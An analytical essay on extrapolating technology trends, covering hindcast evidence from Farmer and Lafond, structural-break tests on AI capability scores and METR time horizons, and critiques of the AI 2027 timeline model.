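In a hindcast, a forecaster makes predictions using only the data available at some past date, then compares the predictions with what followed. This is a harder test than fitting a curve, because a method with enough parameters can match almost any past data without predicting anything.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, ran hindcasts on the costs of 53 technologies as different as transistors, solar panels, polystyrene and Japanese beer. Each forecast assumed that the average yearly change over the previous five years would continue. They made and checked 6,391 forecasts, looking up to 20 years ahead.

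They assumed that the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by a fixed average amount plus a random shock. The shocks are permanent, so an unusually good year lowers the starting point for every later year. A forecast can go wrong because future shocks add up or because the forecaster has misjudged the average rate. If one year's shock has variance *K*², the forecaster has *m* years of data and the horizon is *τ* years, then

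variance of the forecast error = *K*² × (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

The first term comes from the shocks and the second from the misjudged rate, whose effect grows with every year of the forecast. The table gives both in units of *K*².

| Horizon | Years of data | Variance from shocks | Variance from misjudged rate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 10 | 3 | 0.9 | 3.9 |
| 20 years | 10 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
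| 20 years | 50 | 20 | 8 | 28 |

Having fifty years of data instead of ten cuts the variance of a 20-year forecast by about half and the typical error, which is the square root of the variance, by about a third. For solar panels, *K* is about 0.15, so the forecast would typically be off by a factor of 3.2 with ten years of data and 2.2 with fifty. It would still be off by a factor of 2 if the forecaster knew the rate exactly. Misjudging the rate becomes the larger source of error once the horizon is longer than the record, which lends some support to the AI Futures Project's rule of extending a trend only for as long as it has already lasted.

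The actual squared errors were about twice what this formula predicts. Farmer and Lafond attribute the difference to the fact that good and bad years tend to come in runs. When they let part of each shock carry over into the next year, the predicted errors matched the real ones at almost every horizon. With that correction, the totals of 60 and 28 become about 108 and 52. However, they chose the size of the carry-over to match the errors, and the carry-over estimated from the cost data was much smaller. The correction may therefore also make up for something else, such as growth rates that slowly change.

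### What the formula assumes about breaks

The formula assumes that the true growth rate never changes. A shock permanently shifts the level of costs but doesn't affect the change expected the next year. If the rate drifts, the variance of the forecast error eventually grows with roughly the cube of the horizon. This is why, in the earlier example of drifting growth in training compute, a typical error of 1.5-fold after three years became nearly 500-fold after twenty. Fifty years of data would be much less useful in that case, because the oldest years would reflect a rate that no longer applied.

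Farmer and Lafond tested whether growth rates were constant by extending the record behind each forecast from 4 years to 16. The errors shrank about as much as they would if the rates were constant. Some of the technologies did have clear breaks, which contributed to the measured errors, but the breaks were neither large nor common enough to make the forecasts useless.

This result supports extending trends, though the sample makes the support look somewhat stronger than it is. The researchers dropped 13 of their original 66 technologies, including crude oil and nuclear electricity, because their costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record. A forecaster at the time could not have known which ones to drop. The test could therefore have excluded a technology that improved for ten years and then stopped. At horizons beyond 11 years, progress also tended to be a little slower than predicted,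 although few of the records are long enough to check this well.

Farmer and Lafond tested costs, and their exploratory work suggested that production is more likely to depart from exponential growth. Their evidence therefore applies better to the price-performance of chips than to spending or the size of training runs.

They also found that the fastest-improving technologies were the least predictable. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year and follows the same pattern, *K* would be about 0.86. A 20-year forecast from ten years of data would typically be wrong by a factor of about 750, even before correcting for runs of good and bad years. This extrapolates beyond the data, because the fastest-improving technology in the sample, DNA sequencing, improved only 2.3-fold a year.

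Wright's law predicts costs from the total number of units ever produced, so it includes a cause of progress that a simple trend over time leaves out. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared hindcasts from the two methods and found that, in the vast majority of cases, both were wrong in the same direction and by similar amounts. The two methods are nearly equivalent when production grows steadily. Likewise, a compute-based model of AI and a plain trend line will agree for as long as compute grows steadily, so their agreement is weak evidence about what will happen when that steady growth stops.

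### Looking for breaks in AI progress

To test for a structural break, a statistician fits one straight line to the whole series, then fits two lines that meet at a breakpoint, and checks whether the improvement in fit is too large to be due to chance. The bent line always fits at least as well as the straight one. Searching every possible date for a breakpoint also makes it more likely that a chance pattern will look like a break.

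Ho and colleagues ran such a search on the capability scores they had built from 38 benchmarks. Those scores became the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The search placed a break in April 2024. The best models' scores rose by 0.35 points a year before then and 0.69 points a year afterward, or 1.95 times as fast. Using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI later reported a similar result for the index itself, which rose about 90% faster after April 2024.

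The team also tried the method on artificial data, where they knew whether progress had accelerated. With a moderate amount of noise, it detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two or three months. But it also reported an acceleration in 38% of the artificial histories that had none. If one history in five contained a real acceleration and the method never missed one, only about 40% of its alarms would be real. Ho and colleagues recommend using it to flag possible accelerations for further study. The actual change in 2024 fell just short of the twofold increase they counted as a detection.

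They also ran a hindcast from September 2024, a date they chose because it was just before reasoning models appeared. Extending the trend from that point would have only slightly underestimated the following year's progress, since even a near-doubling in pace makes little difference to a one-year forecast. Over three years, however, the old and new rates give forecasts about one point apart, a 40-fold difference in time horizon by the team's own conversion.

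Growth in METR's time horizons seems to have sped up at about the same time. The doubling times below come from its January 2026 update, and the last column shows what each implies.

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth in time horizon over three years |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 48× |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 330× |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 5,100× |

### Break, choice of period or change in measurement

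Both series sped up in 2024, which is some evidence of a real change, since METR's tasks differ from most of the benchmarks in the index. The two series are not independent evidence, however, because both describe largely the same models, and Ho and colleagues found that their scores closely predict METR's horizons.

The choice of period could still explain part of the difference. A trend that starts in 2024 is based on few models, and someone who picks the starting date after looking at the chart can easily pick the beginning of a lucky run. The best check is to look at models that came later. Kokotajlo (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, reports that the models METR had newly evaluated, including Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, continued the fast trend, whereas a lucky run would probably have ended.

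METR also revised its measurements in its January update, and the trend since 2024 came out faster than before. In March 2026, METR corrected its calculations, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. A 20% reduction is about a third of a doubling, or one month of progress at the recent pace. If the correction grew from nothing in early 2024 to 20% two years later, it would lengthen the doubling time from 89 days to about 93, so it cannot account for much of the gap between 89 and 196 days.

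The tasks may matter more than the correction. The series combines three sets of tasks with different properties, and equal steps in time horizon may not mean equal progress, as Nguyen and Fithian found. The capability index doesn't have this particular problem, which is another reason to think the speed-up is at least partly real.

It is harder to say whether the trend will last, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, and the leading models reached that level in the spring of 2026. A result of "at least 16 hours" doesn't show whether progress has slowed down, sped up or continued at the same pace. To follow a doubling time of 89 days for another two years, METR would need tasks that take a skilled person more than two working years.

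### Estimating the same rate again

Forecasters can respond to doubts about a rate by re-estimating it as new data arrive. In April 2026, Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Eli Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Along with other changes, this brought Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

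Constant re-estimation is sensible for short forecasts. But Lucas took it as a sign that the underlying parameters were drifting, and medians that move by more than a year in one quarter are hardly evidence of a stable relationship. Re-estimation also doesn't show which period's rate will apply in the future.

Not all of the shift came from measured trends. Kokotajlo had thought that an automated coder would need an 80% time horizon of three years, but he lowered this to one year because Opus 4.6 impressed him. If the doubling time stayed at four months, that change alone would bring the date forward by about six months.

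### Grading AI 2027

A prediction published in advance gives the strictest test, because nobody can adjust the method after seeing the outcome. The AI Futures Project has graded its own scenario, *AI 2027*, in this way. Kokotajlo reports that events have moved at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. The scenario has a superhuman coder arriving in early 2027, about 23 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, it would arrive after about 35 months, in the spring of 2028, which is close to his new median.

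The forecasters decided which predictions to count and how to combine them, so other graders might get a different percentage. Sarma and colleagues list a shortage of resolved forecasts and independent validation among the field's main weaknesses. They recommend that outsiders test influential models and systematically compare the models' predictions with events, as people do in climate modelling.

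Independent graders would still face the problem that the early part of the scenario is the least disputed. The forecasters' original timeline model gave substantial weight to a path on which the first doubling of the time horizon takes 4.5 months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The table compares this path with one on which every doubling takes 4.5 months.

| Months from the start | Growth with constant doublings | Growth with shortening doublings | Ratio |
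|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3.4× | 3.6× | 1.06 |
| 12 | 6.3× | 7.7× | 1.2 |
| 24 | 40× | 150× | 3.7 |
| 36 | 260× | 40,000× | 155 |
| 45 | 1,000× | Infinite | – |

After eight months, the two paths differ by 6%, which is less than METR's later correction to some of its measurements. A good grade for 2025 is therefore almost no evidence of which path is right, although the model's prediction for 2028 depends on which one is used. Expecting events to keep moving at 65% of the scenario's pace requires a further assumption, because the scenario itself speeds up as AI takes over research.

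### titotal's critique and the reply

In June 2025, the blogger and computational physicist titotal published a long critique of the timeline model, aimed mainly at the shortening doublings. titotal pointed out that the 45 months in the last row do not depend on what AI can do today. With the assumed 10% shortening, the doublings add up to 45 months whether the horizon starts at 15 minutes or at a billionth of a second.

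titotal also fitted two different accelerating curves to METR's 11 data points. Both fitted about equally well, but one became infinite by 2030 while the other gave a horizon of only a few months. When titotal ran the forecasters' model backwards from 2025, it didn't match the horizons of earlier AI systems. It also implied that AI had already sped up research by much more than one of the forecasters believed.

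Lifland and Kokotajlo answered in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*. They agreed that many curves fit the data, and blamed most of the poor backward fit on a programming error. With the error fixed, the accelerating version matched past horizons much better and the exponential version matched them worse. They admitted this was lucky, since they had not run the test before publishing. All the corrections prompted by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, plus a few of their own, moved one version of the model's median date for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029, and lowered the chance of one by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%.

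Yet they concluded, for two conceptual reasons, that they should have given accelerating growth more weight than their original 45%. The first, which also underlies their later model, was that the horizon must eventually become infinite. The second was that very long tasks mostly require the same few skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so an AI that learns these skills should improve on tasks of many lengths at once.

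The first argument depends on how one defines the horizon. METR measures how often an AI succeeds, not whether it beats a person. An AI could outperform everyone on thousand-year projects but still fail at most of them, so its horizon would be finite. The forecasters had made this point in their original write-up. The second argument is more persuasive, but a commenter on the reply wondered whether longer tasks also require abilities that current systems lack, such as learning continuously while working. Neither argument is a reason to choose 10% over 3%, or to expect acceleration to start now instead of in ten years.

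Titotal seems to have been right that the data did not support that particular curve, though the forecasters were right that the data did not rule it out. Later measurements haven't settled the matter. If each doubling since April 2025 had been 10% shorter than the last, the doubling time would have fallen from 4.5 months to about 3.3 by April 2026. The forecasters' estimates that month were 4 and 4.5 months, which suggest a steady pace. METR's figure of 89 days, or 2.9 months, fits acceleration better, but it is an average since 2024 and so includes more than a year before the model's starting date. METR's tasks reached their ceiling about a year after that date, when the two paths in the table differed by only about 20%.

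### Breaks that have not happened yet

No test on data up to 2023 could have found the break of 2024. A series that will bend in 2029 may look exactly like one that won't, even if the method has passed many hindcasts. Whitfill and colleagues' comparison of Llama and Qwen models has the same limit, since it covers only the amounts of compute those developers used. Anyone who claims a trend will last for twenty years therefore needs reasons from outside the series.

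Some of these reasons are physical. Farmer and Lafond give the example of coal power. Fuel makes up about 40% of the cost of coal-fired electricity, and a typical plant turns roughly a third of the coal's energy into power. Doubling that share would only halve the fuel cost, and solar panels make a gain of that size about every 7.5 years. Fuel therefore puts a floor under the cost of coal power that a trend line for the total cost would not show. But the floor is fixed only if the price of coal is. That assumption is also an extrapolation, although from a much longer record, since coal prices have fluctuated for 150 years without a lasting trend. The limit on moving data between AI chips is also conditional, because Epoch AI calculated it for current technology.

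Economic reasons vary in strength. Spending on a training run almost certainly cannot exceed the world's output, but that limit is still years away. Tighter limits, such as the one Epoch AI derived from construction times, are more informative but less certain. The Lucas critique also applies to any argument that depends on how investors behave.

A forecaster can also use history, and the 53 technologies are probably the best general evidence that cost trends tend to persist. To apply that evidence to AI, the forecaster has to assume that AI belongs in the same group. But AI's efficiency has probably improved faster than the cost of any of those technologies fell, and none of them could do the research that improved it.

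Forecasters who can't predict a break can decide beforehand what would make them revise their assumptions. Sarma and colleagues suggest that people who expect AI to develop slowly should do so if AI systems complete several-week software projects on their own, or if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. Such triggers limit how long people keep relying on a twenty-year projection after a break, though they don't make the projection more accurate when it is published. They work only if someone can still measure the quantity in question.
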